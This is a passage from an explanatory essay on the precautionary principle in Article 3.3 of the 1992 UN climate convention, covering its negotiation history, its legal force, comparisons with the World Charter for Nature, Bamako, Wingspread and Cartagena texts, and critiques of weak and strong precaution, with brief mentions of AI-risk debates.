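# The precautionary principle in the 1992 climate convention: Article 3.3, its effects, and precaution about AI risk

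## What Article 3.3 says and what was uncertain in 1992

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should be ready to act against a grave danger before scientists have settled how large the danger is. One of its best-known versions is Article 3.3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the world's first treaty on climate change. Governments adopted the convention in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. It entered into force on 21 March 1994, and almost every state has joined it.

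The central rule of Article 3.3 is that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not postpone measures merely because the science is incomplete. The rule is subject to the condition that climate policies should be cost-effective. Lawyers have since argued over the paragraph in national and international courts, and people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence make similar arguments. Whether the rule changes any decisions is harder to judge, and requires knowing what kind of treaty it belongs to and what scientists knew when governments agreed to it.

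### Principles and commitments in a framework treaty

A framework convention is a treaty in which governments agree on an objective, some broad duties and a set of institutions, leaving specific targets to later agreements, often called protocols. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, finds no legal definition or fixed model for this type of treaty, and doubts that the two-step method makes agreement any easier. The secretariat of the climate convention (UNFCCC) gives the example of the treaty on long-range air pollution, whose members added separate protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds.

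According to Depledge's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (2019), the climate convention's drafters knew that it would not solve climate change by itself and expected to strengthen it as political will and knowledge grew. Governments later did so through the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means human-caused. The convention gives no number for that level. Depledge writes that science in the early 1990s could not have supplied one, and that the choice is ultimately political anyway.

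Article 4 contains the commitments, and its usual verb is "shall". Every party shall compile inventories of its emissions and run a national programme to limit them. Developed countries shall also adopt policies to reduce theirs. Article 3 contains the principles. Its opening line says that parties "shall be guided" by them, but the numbered paragraphs that follow use "should". A country that never submits an inventory is clearly in breach, but it is much harder to show that a country failed to be guided by a principle. The United States wanted this difference, and Depledge records that it worked to limit the legal implications of Article 3. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) kept the distinction. It placed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply legal rules, and dealt with the obligations separately.

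Article 4 is weaker than its verb suggests, though. The best-known number in the convention is the 1990 level of emissions, to which developed countries were supposed to return by 2000, but they did not flatly promise to do so. In the treaty (United Nations, 1992), the 1990 level appears in a clause about reporting, which says that developed countries shall submit information on their policies "with the aim of returning" to it. The date is in a different clause, where the same countries only recognise that returning to earlier levels by the end of the decade would help. Governments did promise to review whether these commitments were adequate in light of the best available science, at the first session of the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body, and again before the end of 1998.

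### What scientists were sure of in 1990

The negotiators could work from the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 1990. The IPCC has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. In its *Policymakers Summary*, the scientists sorted their findings by how sure they were of each.

Climate scientists were certain that a natural greenhouse effect keeps the Earth warmer than it would otherwise be. They were also certain that human emissions were substantially raising the concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and the industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons, and that this would warm the surface further. Carbon dioxide had risen 26%, from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 353 in 1990.

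The IPCC predicted that if governments did little or nothing, the global average temperature would rise by about 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. Even 0.3°C per decade was faster than any warming in the past 10,000 years. It implied about 1°C of further warming by 2025 and 3°C before 2100, by which time the sea would be about 65 centimetres higher. Under the strictest emission controls the panel considered, the rate fell to about 0.1°C per decade. The range around 0.3°C reflected uncertainty about how the climate would respond, while the difference between 0.3°C and 0.1°C depended on what governments would do.

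Much of the scientific uncertainty was about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The 1990 assessment put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 2.5°C. Warming at the low end might be a nuisance that rich countries could adapt to, but warming at the high end, three times as large, would be much worse.

Scientists had long been trying to determine the number. In *Climate change*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, Grassl and Metz trace the attempts back to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated 3–5°C in 1896. Calculations in the 1950s and early 1960s gave 2.5°C without clouds, less than 2°C with them, and nearly 10°C in one much-disputed treatment of water vapour. Clouds were the greatest difficulty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. In 1972, a researcher calculated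 that raising the tops of the world's clouds by 600 metres would have the same effect as 2°C of warming.

The IPCC listed four things it did not understand well enough: clouds, which strongly influence the size of the warming; oceans, which control its timing and pattern; polar ice sheets, which affect sea level; and the sources and sinks of greenhouse gases. A sink is anything that takes a greenhouse gas out of the air, such as a growing forest. The panel also had low confidence in the detail of regional forecasts. It expected research to reduce these uncertainties but could not rule out surprises.

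No one could yet show human-caused warming in the observations, and this was the uncertainty that mattered most in public argument. The world had warmed by 0.3–0.6°C over the previous hundred years, which was roughly what climate models predicted but also about the size of the climate's natural swings. The warming might therefore be largely natural. The IPCC pointed out that it was just as possible that natural cooling had hidden a human effect larger than the measured warming. The panel did not expect unequivocal detection for a decade or more.

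People who cited the uncertainty as a reason for calm tended to leave out the possibility that it could make things worse. Since it could make things either better or worse, it was a poor reason to assume the better case.

In the convention's preamble, the negotiators acknowledged "many uncertainties in predictions of climate change" and named timing, magnitude and regional patterns, the same three items as in the scientists' summary and in the same order. The evidence took years to strengthen. The IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, and by 2007 it had very high confidence that the net effect of human activity since 1750 was warming. Between those years, according to Grassl and Metz, the European Environment Agency left climate change out of its first volume of case studies on early warnings because there still seemed to be too much legitimate controversy.

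### The text of the paragraph

Article 3.3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) has four sentences. In the first, governments agree that they should take "precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change, whether by anticipating, preventing or minimizing them, and should also lessen its harm. This is the paragraph's only positive instruction about precaution, and it specifies no amount or date. The convention's list of definitions does not explain what makes a measure precautionary.

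Under the best-known part of Article 3.3, governments should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing precautionary measures when they face "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The damage need only be one or the other, so serious damage qualifies even if it can be reversed. Governments did not define either adjective. Because the article requires only threats of damage, no one has to show that the damage has begun, which no one could have done in 1992.

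The bar on postponement is narrow, ruling out only a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. A government may still postpone a measure because it costs too much or because richer countries ought to go first. It may even postpone without giving a reason, though that would be hard to reconcile with the article's opening sentence, which calls for precautionary measures. The article also doesn't require any company or state to prove that its emissions are harmless. This is the weak form of precaution. In the strong form, uncertainty about grave harm is itself a reason for restraint, or for requiring whoever wants to proceed to prove that doing so is safe.

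The word "full" also matters, because lacking full certainty is different from lacking evidence. In 1990 there was a great deal of evidence about climate change, some of it beyond reasonable dispute. The text sets no minimum level of evidence for the rule to apply. This gap hardly mattered for climate change, since the basic physics was secure, but it would matter a lot for a danger with a weaker scientific base.

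In the same sentence, the drafters added that governments should take into account the need for climate policies to be cost-effective, so as to ensure "global benefits at the lowest possible cost". According to Depledge, the main dispute over the paragraph was how to include this condition. A policy is cost-effective if it reaches a given goal as cheaply as possible, whether or not the goal is worth the cost.

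The remaining two sentences get much less attention, and both follow from the concern with cost. The first says that "to achieve this", policies should be comprehensive. They should suit different social and economic conditions, include adaptation, and cover every economic sector and all relevant sources and sinks of greenhouse gases, as well as the reservoirs that store them. A country that considers methane from landfills and carbon in forests, as well as power stations, has more chances of finding a cheap reduction. The second says that interested parties may carry out their efforts "cooperatively". Depledge reads this as an implicit endorsement of market-based mechanisms, through which one country can pay for reductions in another where they cost less.

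### Why delay was the issue

Article 3.3's rule about excuses for delay matters because carbon dioxide stays in the air long after it is emitted. The IPCC put its atmospheric lifetime at between 50 and 200 years. The panel calculated that if all human emissions had stopped in 1990, about half of the increase that people had caused would still be in the air in 2100. City smog, by contrast, clears soon after the traffic stops, so a government that waits for better evidence can still fix most of the problem later.

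Steady emissions therefore do not produce a steady concentration. To hold carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration, the world would have needed to cut emissions immediately by more than 60%. For methane, which lasts only about ten years in the atmosphere, a cut of 15–20% would have been enough. The convention's aim for developed countries, a return to 1990 emissions, could only have slowed the build-up. The objective in Article 2 would eventually require much larger cuts.

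The panel's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much carbon dioxide would build up during a wait for proof. In 1990 the concentration was rising by 1.8 parts per million a year. The scientists thought it would probably take at least about ten years to detect the human signal beyond doubt. Ten years at the 1990 rate would add 18 parts per million, a quarter of the total increase since the eighteenth century. The oceans delay warming by at least several decades, as Grassl and Metz explain, so by the time a signal stood out clearly, further warming would already be on its way. The IPCC also warned that the longer emissions kept growing, the deeper later cuts would have to be to stabilise concentrations at any given level.

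In 1992 a government could truthfully say "we do not know enough yet", and it could keep saying so for years while the stock of gas grew. That made uncertainty a powerful reason to delay, and in Article 3.3 governments agreed that it should not be enough by itself. This does not prove that they should have cut emissions hard in 1992. Waiting has advantages too, and economists argued about them for much of the decade.

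Whether the agreement made any difference is something one can only find out decision by decision, by asking the same four questions each time:

1. What was uncertain?
2. What measure was up for decision?
3. What precautionary text or argument did anyone invoke?
4. Would the decision have been different without it?

The third question covers arguments as well as texts because people often appeal to precaution without a treaty to support them, as they do over artificial intelligence. The fourth is the hardest to answer because politicians and judges usually have several reasons for what they do, and a principle they mention in passing may not have influenced the result.

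Governments set the convention's aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels while the size and timing of warming were uncertain. But they negotiated that aim together with the precautionary principle in Article 3.3, so the principle can hardly count as its cause. The first Conference of the Parties, in 1995, was a better test of the principle's effect, because Article 3.3 was by then in force and the parties had to decide whether their commitments went far enough.

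## How the wording was negotiated, 1990 to 1992

Delegates from 34 governments agreed to the central sentence of Article 3.3 in May 1990, two years before governments adopted the convention. They met in Bergen, Norway, at what *May 16, 1990* (All Our Yesterdays, 2026) describes as a large UN conference on sustainable development. They declared that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason for postponing measures against environmental degradation.

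Over the next two years, governments kept that sentence and negotiated the words around it. The table compares the Bergen text with the later wording in the ministerial declaration of the Second World Climate Conference, Article 3.3, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the statement of general principles that governments issued at the Earth Summit.

| Text | Term for the idea | Rule about delay | Conditions and limits |
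|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen declaration, May 1990 | "precautionary principle" | Lack of full certainty "should not" be a reason for postponing measures against environmental degradation | None about cost |
| Second World Climate Conference, November 1990 | precautionary principle | Governments must take response measures without delay, despite remaining uncertainty | No agreed targets for emissions |
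| Article 3.3, May 1992 | "precautionary measures" | "should not", covering all precautionary measures on climate change | Policies should be cost-effective and suit different social and economic conditions |
| Rio Principle 15, June 1992 | "precautionary approach" | "shall not", covering only "cost-effective measures" | States apply the approach "according to their capabilities" |

### Two declarations in 1990

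In the Bergen paragraph, which the Parliament of Australia reprinted in *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), the ministers wrote that policies "must" be based on the precautionary principle and that environmental measures "must" "anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of damage. They used "should" only in the sentence about delay. They did not mention cost, so a government that found a measure too expensive could not cite the text in support. Bergen was a political declaration that created no legal duties, so the ministers risked little by using strong verbs.

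The Geneva conference that autumn dealt with climate alone. First, 747 scientists and technical experts met and called for strong measures to reduce emissions, despite the remaining uncertainties. Ministers from 137 states and the European Community then spent days working on a declaration. As the UNFCCC recounts in *The Second World Climate Conference*, they recognised the precautionary principle, along with equity and the different responsibilities of countries according to their level of development. They also agreed that response measures should not be delayed until the science was settled.

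The ministers could not agree on a numerical target for emissions and left all such targets out. The European Community already had a target of holding carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and some delegates and observers thought developed countries should accept at least that. The ministers evidently saw no contradiction in accepting precaution and refusing a target in the same document, which suggests that the principle alone committed them to rather little.

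### What the negotiators wanted

The UN General Assembly set up the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on 21 December 1990. Developing countries had opposed a committee under the UN's weather and environment agencies. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2009), they felt that the IPCC's scientific work did not fully meet their concerns, and they insisted that a new treaty should not hold back their economic development. More than 140 states took part in the negotiations, which had to finish in time for the Earth Summit. According to the UNFCCC, they took less than seventeen months.

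The small island states wanted the strongest form of precaution. Vanuatu submitted their proposal in June 1991 on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), whose members feared that rising seas could end their existence as countries. *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* defines the precautionary principle as establishing "a duty to take measures" before there is conclusive scientific proof of harm. AOSIS also wanted governments to interpret the whole convention in the context of its principles, so precaution would have affected how they read every commitment.

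The islands' text was more careful than Article 3.3 in one respect, because the duty would arise only where there was "sufficient evidence to identify a threat" of serious or irreversible harm. Article 3.3 has no such threshold. The islands had little to lose by including one, since the IPCC's first assessment would easily have met it.

Oil-exporting countries worried that limits on fossil fuels would cut their income. In June 1991 Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union proposed three paragraphs of the Geneva ministerial declaration as possible elements of the treaty. Their submission appears in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Compilation of Possible Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991). The declaration was a safe starting text for oil exporters because ministers had already accepted it and it contained no targets.

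The European Community's members had their target for 2000 and accepted precaution as a legal principle, at least among themselves. In the Treaty on European Union of February 1992, they agreed that the Community's environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle".

The United States accepted in principle that the world needed an agreement, but it did not want any binding obligation to reduce emissions. It also worked to limit the legal implications of the proposed article of principles.

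### How the drafts changed

In August 1991 the officers of the working group on commitments combined the proposals into one paper, the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Texte de synthèse fondé sur les propositions de délégations* (1991). Under its paragraph headed "precautionary principle", lack of certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures, so cost was already part of the rule. The same sentence gave high priority to resolving the main uncertainties about the causes and effects of climate change, so it contained something for both governments that wanted action and those that wanted more research.

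The working group discussed the principles in Nairobi that September, and representatives of 45 states spoke. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, urged the negotiators not to wait for certainty. According to the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (1991), he told them to proceed on the precautionary principle of "anticipate and prevent", and to consider the costs of inaction as well as those of a response.

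By December the list had grown to eleven numbered principles, with precaution fifth. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991) has "cost-effective" in square brackets in the sentence about delay, which means that governments had not agreed on the term. In Principle 9, the statement that climate policies should be cost-effective and comprehensive has no brackets. The precaution paragraph no longer had the clause about resolving uncertainties, but the draft commitments included a similar one, and research to reduce the uncertainties became a commitment in Article 4 of the final treaty.

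By February 1992, cost-effectiveness appeared in several parts of the draft. That month the secretariat set related passages side by side in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Technical Review of the Consolidated Working Document* (1992). The review listed cost-effectiveness in the preamble, the principles and the general commitments, in addition to the disputed words in the precaution paragraph.

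Between then and May the negotiators settled the matter by joining principles 5 and 9. As a result, about half of Article 3.3 is about keeping the cost of climate policy low, although the paragraph is famous for precaution. The first half is recognisably the December text on precaution. The condition about "global benefits" at the lowest possible cost and the instruction to cover all relevant sources, sinks and economic sectors both come from principle 9.

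Joining the two principles also changed the rule slightly. If governments had removed the December brackets and kept the words inside, the rule against delay would have covered only cost-effective measures. An unwilling government could then have argued that a particular measure was not cost-effective and so fell outside the rule. In the final version, the rule covers every precautionary measure, and governments are to take cost-effectiveness into account. This is slightly better for anyone who wants early action, though a government that objects to the cost can find support in either version.

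Other late changes weakened the paragraph. In the December text, precautionary measures "must" anticipate, prevent, attack or minimise the causes of climate change. In May, "attack" was dropped, and the parties "should" take measures to "anticipate, prevent or minimize" those causes. The Bergen ministers had joined their verbs with "and", but Article 3.3 uses "or", so a government that only reduces its emissions somewhat still complies with the wording.

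### What the United States gained

The December list had no opening words. It began directly with a right to development, and several of its paragraphs laid a "duty" or an "obligation" on "all States". The finished article differs in several ways that suited the United States:

- It has an opening line, under which the parties "shall be guided, inter alia, by" the principles as they pursue the objective and implement the treaty. "Inter alia" means "among other things", so a government may also weigh considerations that are not on the list.
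- It addresses "Parties" where the draft had "States". A principle addressed to all states looks like a rule of general international law, which could bind even a country that never joined. A principle for parties applies only within the convention.
- The usual verb is "should".
- A footnote to the treaty explains that the titles of articles are there solely to assist the reader. The heading "Principles" therefore adds no legal weight to what follows it.

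The United States was not the source of all the soft wording, since the "should" in the sentence about delay came from Bergen, before the committee existed. It was probably more worried about other items on the December list than about precaution. These included an equal right of all the world's inhabitants to the atmosphere, a common level of carbon dioxide emissions per person for countries to converge on, and two versions of a duty to compensate others for climate damage. A country with very high emissions per person had much more to fear from these than from a sentence about scientific certainty. Governments dropped them from the final article and put the remaining principles, including precaution, under the same cautious opening line.

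### The Rio version

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and Article 3.3 came from different committees, and Principle 15 covers the whole environment. It is often mistaken for a restatement of Article 3.3 because governments issued it a month later. United Nations papers from the Principle 15 committee list proposals from Japan, Canada, Australia, the European Community's members and four Nordic countries, among others.

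Principle 15 is firmer than the convention because states "shall" apply precaution widely, and lack of full certainty "shall not" be a reason for delay. It is also looser, because it protects only "cost-effective measures" from delay. The same words had stood in brackets in the climate committee's December draft.

The phrase "according to their capabilities" allows a poor country to do less than a rich one, but it qualifies only the sentence about applying precaution, not the one about delay. A government with little money may therefore take fewer precautions, but it should not cite scientific uncertainty to put off a cost-effective measure it can afford.

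The verb and the kind of document matter more than the much-discussed change from "principle" to "approach". A principle sounds like a rule of law, while an approach sounds like a way of making policy that a government is free to vary. But governments did not use the two words consistently. In their 1987 declaration on the North Sea, ministers referred to a "precautionary approach" and, a few paragraphs later, to "the principle of precautionary action". Article 3.3 uses neither word and refers only to "precautionary measures".

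Governments wrote "shall" in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which does not bind anyone as a treaty does, but "should" in the climate convention of the same year, which is a binding treaty.

### Whether the paragraph binds

Lawyers agree that the convention as a whole is binding. Their disagreement is about whether a country can break Article 3.3.

Daniel Bodansky, who published a commentary on the convention in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 1993, explains in a 2016 article on the Paris Agreement that a binding treaty can contain provisions that create no legal obligation. Whether a provision creates one, he writes, depends on its language, for example on whether it uses "shall" or "should". Rajamani finds many such provisions in the Paris Agreement and thinks that they serve to "provide context, offer reassurances and construct narratives". On this approach, Article 3.3 is a recommendation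 because it uses "should", and its lack of any amount or date supports the same reading.

The argument that the precautionary principle has some binding force rests on the word "shall" in the opening line of Article 3. Being guided by the principle requires less than obeying it, but a government would at least have to consider precaution when it decides on climate measures, and have some reason for setting it aside.

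Suppose a minister cancels a planned limit on methane from landfills and gives incomplete science as the only reason. If "should" settles the question, the minister has ignored a recommendation but broken no rule. If "shall be guided" creates a duty, there is a fair argument that the government has breached it by relying on exactly the excuse the principle is meant to discourage. If the minister also mentions the cost to local councils, the argument for a breach becomes very weak, because Article 3.3 itself includes cost as a consideration and "inter alia" allows others. The dispute therefore affects the result only when a government gives uncertainty as its sole reason for delay, which governments with competent lawyers will rarely do.

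A principle can have legal effects without being a rule that anyone can break. In *Legal Principles Relating to Climate Change*, a report for the International Law Association, Rajamani, Peel and colleagues (2014) write that legal principles provide considerations that decision-makers "must take into account". Principles may set limits, give guidance or help to resolve conflicts between other rules. Article 4, for instance, requires every party to have a programme for limiting climate change but doesn't specify what it must contain. If a party defends a weak programme by saying that the science is still unsettled, whoever is judging the programme can use Article 3.3 to reject that defence. International courts considered arguments of this kind in 2024 and 2025.

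The association's committee went further in its own draft articles, changing the convention's "Parties should protect" the climate system to "States shall protect" it. Those two changes reverse what the United States had gained in 1992. But the committee was a group of legal scholars proposing a text, and its legal principles included "emerging" ones as well as binding ones, so its choice of verb is weak evidence of what states have accepted.

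The wording of other treaties from the same year supports the more modest view of Article 3.3. In the 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea, governments agreed that they "shall apply the precautionary principle", so they could write an explicit duty of precaution when they wanted one. In the climate convention, they agreed to be guided by precaution, which probably obliges a party to take it seriously but leaves the party free to decide how much to do.

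## Stronger statements of precaution and how they differ

Ten years before adopting the climate convention, governments endorsed a text with a much stronger form of precaution than the weak one in Article 3.3. That text and three later ones are especially well known, and their requirements differ quite a bit from one another.

### The four texts

Paragraph 11 of the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) sets stricter rules for activities that appear more dangerous. It requires people to avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Activities likely to pose a "significant risk" need an exhaustive examination beforehand, and their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the potential harm is "not fully understood", these activities "should not proceed".

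The rule about stopping is nearly the opposite of Article 3.3, because it makes incomplete knowledge a reason to stop an activity. Scientists rarely understand an activity's effects fully, so a government that took the rule literally would approve very little, and proponents would seldom get to compare benefits with damage.

Governments probably accepted such a strict rule because the charter is a resolution, not a treaty. Even so, they used "shall" throughout paragraph 11 except in the rule about stopping, where they used "should". The United States cast the only vote against the charter.

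African governments put precaution into a binding treaty, the Bamako Convention, in January 1991. The treaty's main purpose is to ban imports of hazardous waste into Africa. The ban covers all hazardous waste from non-member countries, "for any reason", regardless of how much is known about a particular cargo.

The treaty's precautionary clause is about pollution within Africa. Each party "shall strive" to prevent the release of substances that "may cause harm", without waiting for scientific proof. "Shall strive" obliges a government only to try, but the harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the clause has no condition about cost. The governments did consider cost. A few lines earlier, they agreed to minimise hazardous waste "taking into account social, technological and economic aspects", but they left those words out of the precautionary clause.

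The Bamako parties also rejected a common way of regulating pollution, in which a government estimates how much the environment can absorb and permits emissions up to that amount. The OECD's *Uncertainty and Precaution* (2001) explains that this method relies on scientists to predict threats accurately and in time. The parties chose clean production instead and excluded filters and scrubbers from its definition, so a factory has to change its materials or its process rather than clean its smoke.

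The Wingspread Statement of January 1998 came from a private meeting and binds no one. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators from the United States, Canada and Europe. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect (SEHN, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). They wanted the activity's proponent, not the public, to bear the burden of proof.

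The participants thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult task of proving what had harmed them. Like the Bamako parties, they set no threshold of seriousness and did not mention cost, but they did not demand a ban. A warning label could be a precautionary measure. They also asked for an open process that would examine every alternative, including "no action". The organisers were stricter in their own summary, writing that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness".

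The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted under the Convention on Biological Diversity in January 2000, regulates trade in living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of a new organism for release into the environment, the importing country receives a notification. Under Article 10, the country then has 270 days to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent" the country from deciding to avoid or minimise that harm.

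*An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003) describes this as a right to base the decision on precaution, and notes that it was among the most contentious issues in the negotiations. Because each government may choose whether to use the right, two neighbouring countries with the same incomplete evidence about the same maize could decide differently without breaking the protocol. The right is useful because an exporting country might otherwise challenge a refusal made without proof of harm as an unlawful trade barrier.

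The right has limits. The importing country must base its decision on a scientifically sound risk assessment, and it must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally. But it can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and the notifier to pay for it.

### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" can mean either the duty to produce evidence or the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. The Wingspread participants wanted both to fall on the proponent. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government can make the exporter produce the evidence and then accept the remaining uncertainty itself. If the government never replies, the exporter still cannot assume consent. Article 3.3 has no rule about either burden.

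How much a company must prove also matters. It might have to show that its product is harmless, that the risk is acceptable, or that the benefits outweigh the risk. Hardly any product would pass the first test, but many would pass the third.

National laws differ on this too. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, a Swedish law of 1969 let authorities restrict or ban an activity without showing that it would cause damage, provided the risk was not too remote. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, contrasts two American systems. A drug company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a new medicine. Under the chemicals law of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the government had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. This gave manufacturers little reason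 to investigate whether their chemicals were harmful, and basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in everyday products. Campaigners who want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligent AI are asking for something like the system for medicines.

### Two ways to classify the principle

Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, takes the regulator's point of view. Stewart distinguishes four versions of the principle:

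- **Non-preclusion:** uncertainty should not automatically prevent the regulation of an activity that might do significant harm.
- **Margin of safety:** regulators should keep an activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted an adverse effect.
- **Best available technology:** an activity that might do significant harm must use the best technology available, unless its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.
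- **Prohibitory:** regulators should forbid such an activity unless its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

Wiener and Rogers (2002) distinguish three versions of the precautionary principle in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*. In the mildest, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In a more aggressive version, uncertainty justifies action. In the most aggressive, uncertainty shifts the burden of proof, and the activity must wait until its proponent shows that the risk is nil or acceptable.

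Article 3.3 is usually classed as an example of the mildest version in both schemes, and its sentence about delay certainly belongs there. Its opening sentence, which calls for precautionary measures without specifying any, is a little closer to the claim that uncertainty justifies action.

The other texts are harder to classify in Wiener and Rogers's scheme. The charter's rule about stopping is prohibitory. The two main sentences of the Wingspread Statement belong to different versions, since one calls for action and the other shifts the burden of proof. The Cartagena clause is a non-preclusion version, although it operates inside an approval system that already favours the importing country.

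The Bamako Convention can be classed as strong or weak precaution, depending on the test. It seems strong because its parties must try to prevent releases that may cause any harm. Sachs cites the same clause as an example of weak precaution because, in his scheme, a strong principle must shift the burden of proof, and Bamako does not.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea of a scale from weak to strong precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them by strength. This conclusion is probably too pessimistic about legal texts, which one can at least compare on a single point, such as who has to prove what. But "strong" and "weak" are only rough labels, because a text can be strong on one point and weak on another.

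### A licence for a coal power station

Suppose that in 1992 a company applies for a licence for a 1,000-megawatt coal power station. The station would emit roughly 5 or 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about one part in 4,000 of the world's fossil fuel emissions at the time. The regulator knows that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but not by how much. The table shows what the regulator would do about the carbon dioxide under each of Stewart's versions.

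| Version | What the regulator has to do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Consider a limit despite the uncertainty, together with cost and the need for electricity | A licence, with or without a limit |
| Margin of safety | Find a harmless level and keep emissions below it | A licence only if the station fits under a cap, which nobody had set |
| Best available technology | Require the best technology, unless the company shows there is no appreciable risk | A licence for a more efficient station |
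| Prohibitory | Refuse, unless the company shows there is no appreciable risk | A refusal, if the regulator considers all such stations together |

Under non-preclusion, the regulator may not dismiss a limit on carbon dioxide merely because scientists disagree about climate sensitivity. But it can still grant an unconditional licence because the region is short of electricity or a limit would cost too much. Article 3.3 would leave the regulator in much the same position.

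The margin of safety works well for a pollutant like sulphur dioxide, because scientists can look for a harmless dose and regulators can set a limit below it. It works badly for carbon dioxide. No one had yet observed harm clearly due to human emissions, so a limit based on observed harm would have allowed almost any amount. The IPCC expected warming to continue even under the strictest controls it considered, so a limit based on predicted harm would have ruled out nearly all emissions. The harm also depends on the total in the atmosphere, so the regulator would need a global cap and a way of dividing it among power stations.

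The rule on best available technology would let the company build its station, but to a higher standard. Raising the efficiency of a coal station from 35% to 42% cuts the carbon dioxide from each unit of electricity by a sixth. Scrubbers would remove sulphur but not carbon dioxide. The saving is modest if the regulator takes the rule to mean the best way to burn coal. If the regulator takes it to mean the best way to generate electricity, it might require a gas-fired station, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide.

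The prohibitory version seems to require the regulator to refuse the station, but the company can reply that one station adds too little to the world's emissions to have a measurable effect on the climate. If the regulator accepts this, the station passes even the strictest test, and so would every other station in the world if assessed individually. If the regulator instead considers all stations together, it has to refuse this one and, by the same reasoning, new gas-fired stations and cement works too.

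### Truism or paralysis

Critics object to the weak and strong forms of the principle for different reasons. Sachs reports that the law professor Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but calls it a "truism". Wiener and Rogers similarly argue that every decision involves some uncertainty, so telling regulators that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction gives them little help in deciding what to do.

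This fairly describes what the weak form leaves out, but people do deny truisms when it suits them, and the law can also make uncertainty an obstacle to action. Wiener and Rogers describe the US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, which required the workplace safety agency to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could regulate. The court did not require full certainty, but gaps in the evidence often stop regulators who must prove a risk before acting, so the weak form is more than a platitude for them.

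Sunstein's objection to the strong form is much better known. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the principle should be rejected because "it leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks. If any uncertain risk of harm is enough to rule out a course of action, the principle rules out every course of action, including inaction.

If the regulator refuses to license the coal station, the region may keep older, dirtier stations running or build a nuclear station, which also has uncertain risks, or some people may go without heating in winter. A strict reading of the strong form forbids all of these, as well as the new coal station. Wiener and Rogers add that the demand for proof of safety "could swallow itself", because regulation is also a human activity. A regulation's proponents would have to prove that it was safe before the government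 could adopt it.

This dispute involves two kinds of mistake. A false negative is judging something safe when it is harmful, and a false positive is judging something harmful when it is safe. The strong form reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Some of its supporters think this is worthwhile because false negatives kill people and false positives only cost money. Wiener and Rogers answer that false positives can kill people too, for instance if a regulator keeps a useful medicine off the market.

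Sachs defends the strong form by narrowing it. He would apply it only to serious threats, and only as a presumption that the proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable. The duty to prove safety would fall on private companies, and legislators would consider the risks of regulation when writing the law. He also points out that the review of new medicines has long worked this way without halting medicine.

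That is a good answer for a new chemical, since a factory can usually keep using an older one while the supplier tests the new one. It is less convincing for electricity. People need power from some source, every source has risks, and a regulator could not use a presumption against all of them to decide which to license.

Vagueness is another common complaint. Turner and Hartzell (2004) find that the Wingspread wording does not settle who should pay for precaution, how much is too much, or what to do when protecting the environment conflicts with protecting health. Stewart would drop the strong versions, arguing that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution. He would have regulators give weight to people's aversion to very large harms and to the value of learning more before they allow a risky activity. This test is more flexible, but regulators could use it to justify a wide range of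 decisions.

### Maximin and consistency

Two philosophers have tried to state a precautionary principle that is stronger than a truism but does not forbid everything. Stephen Gardiner started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

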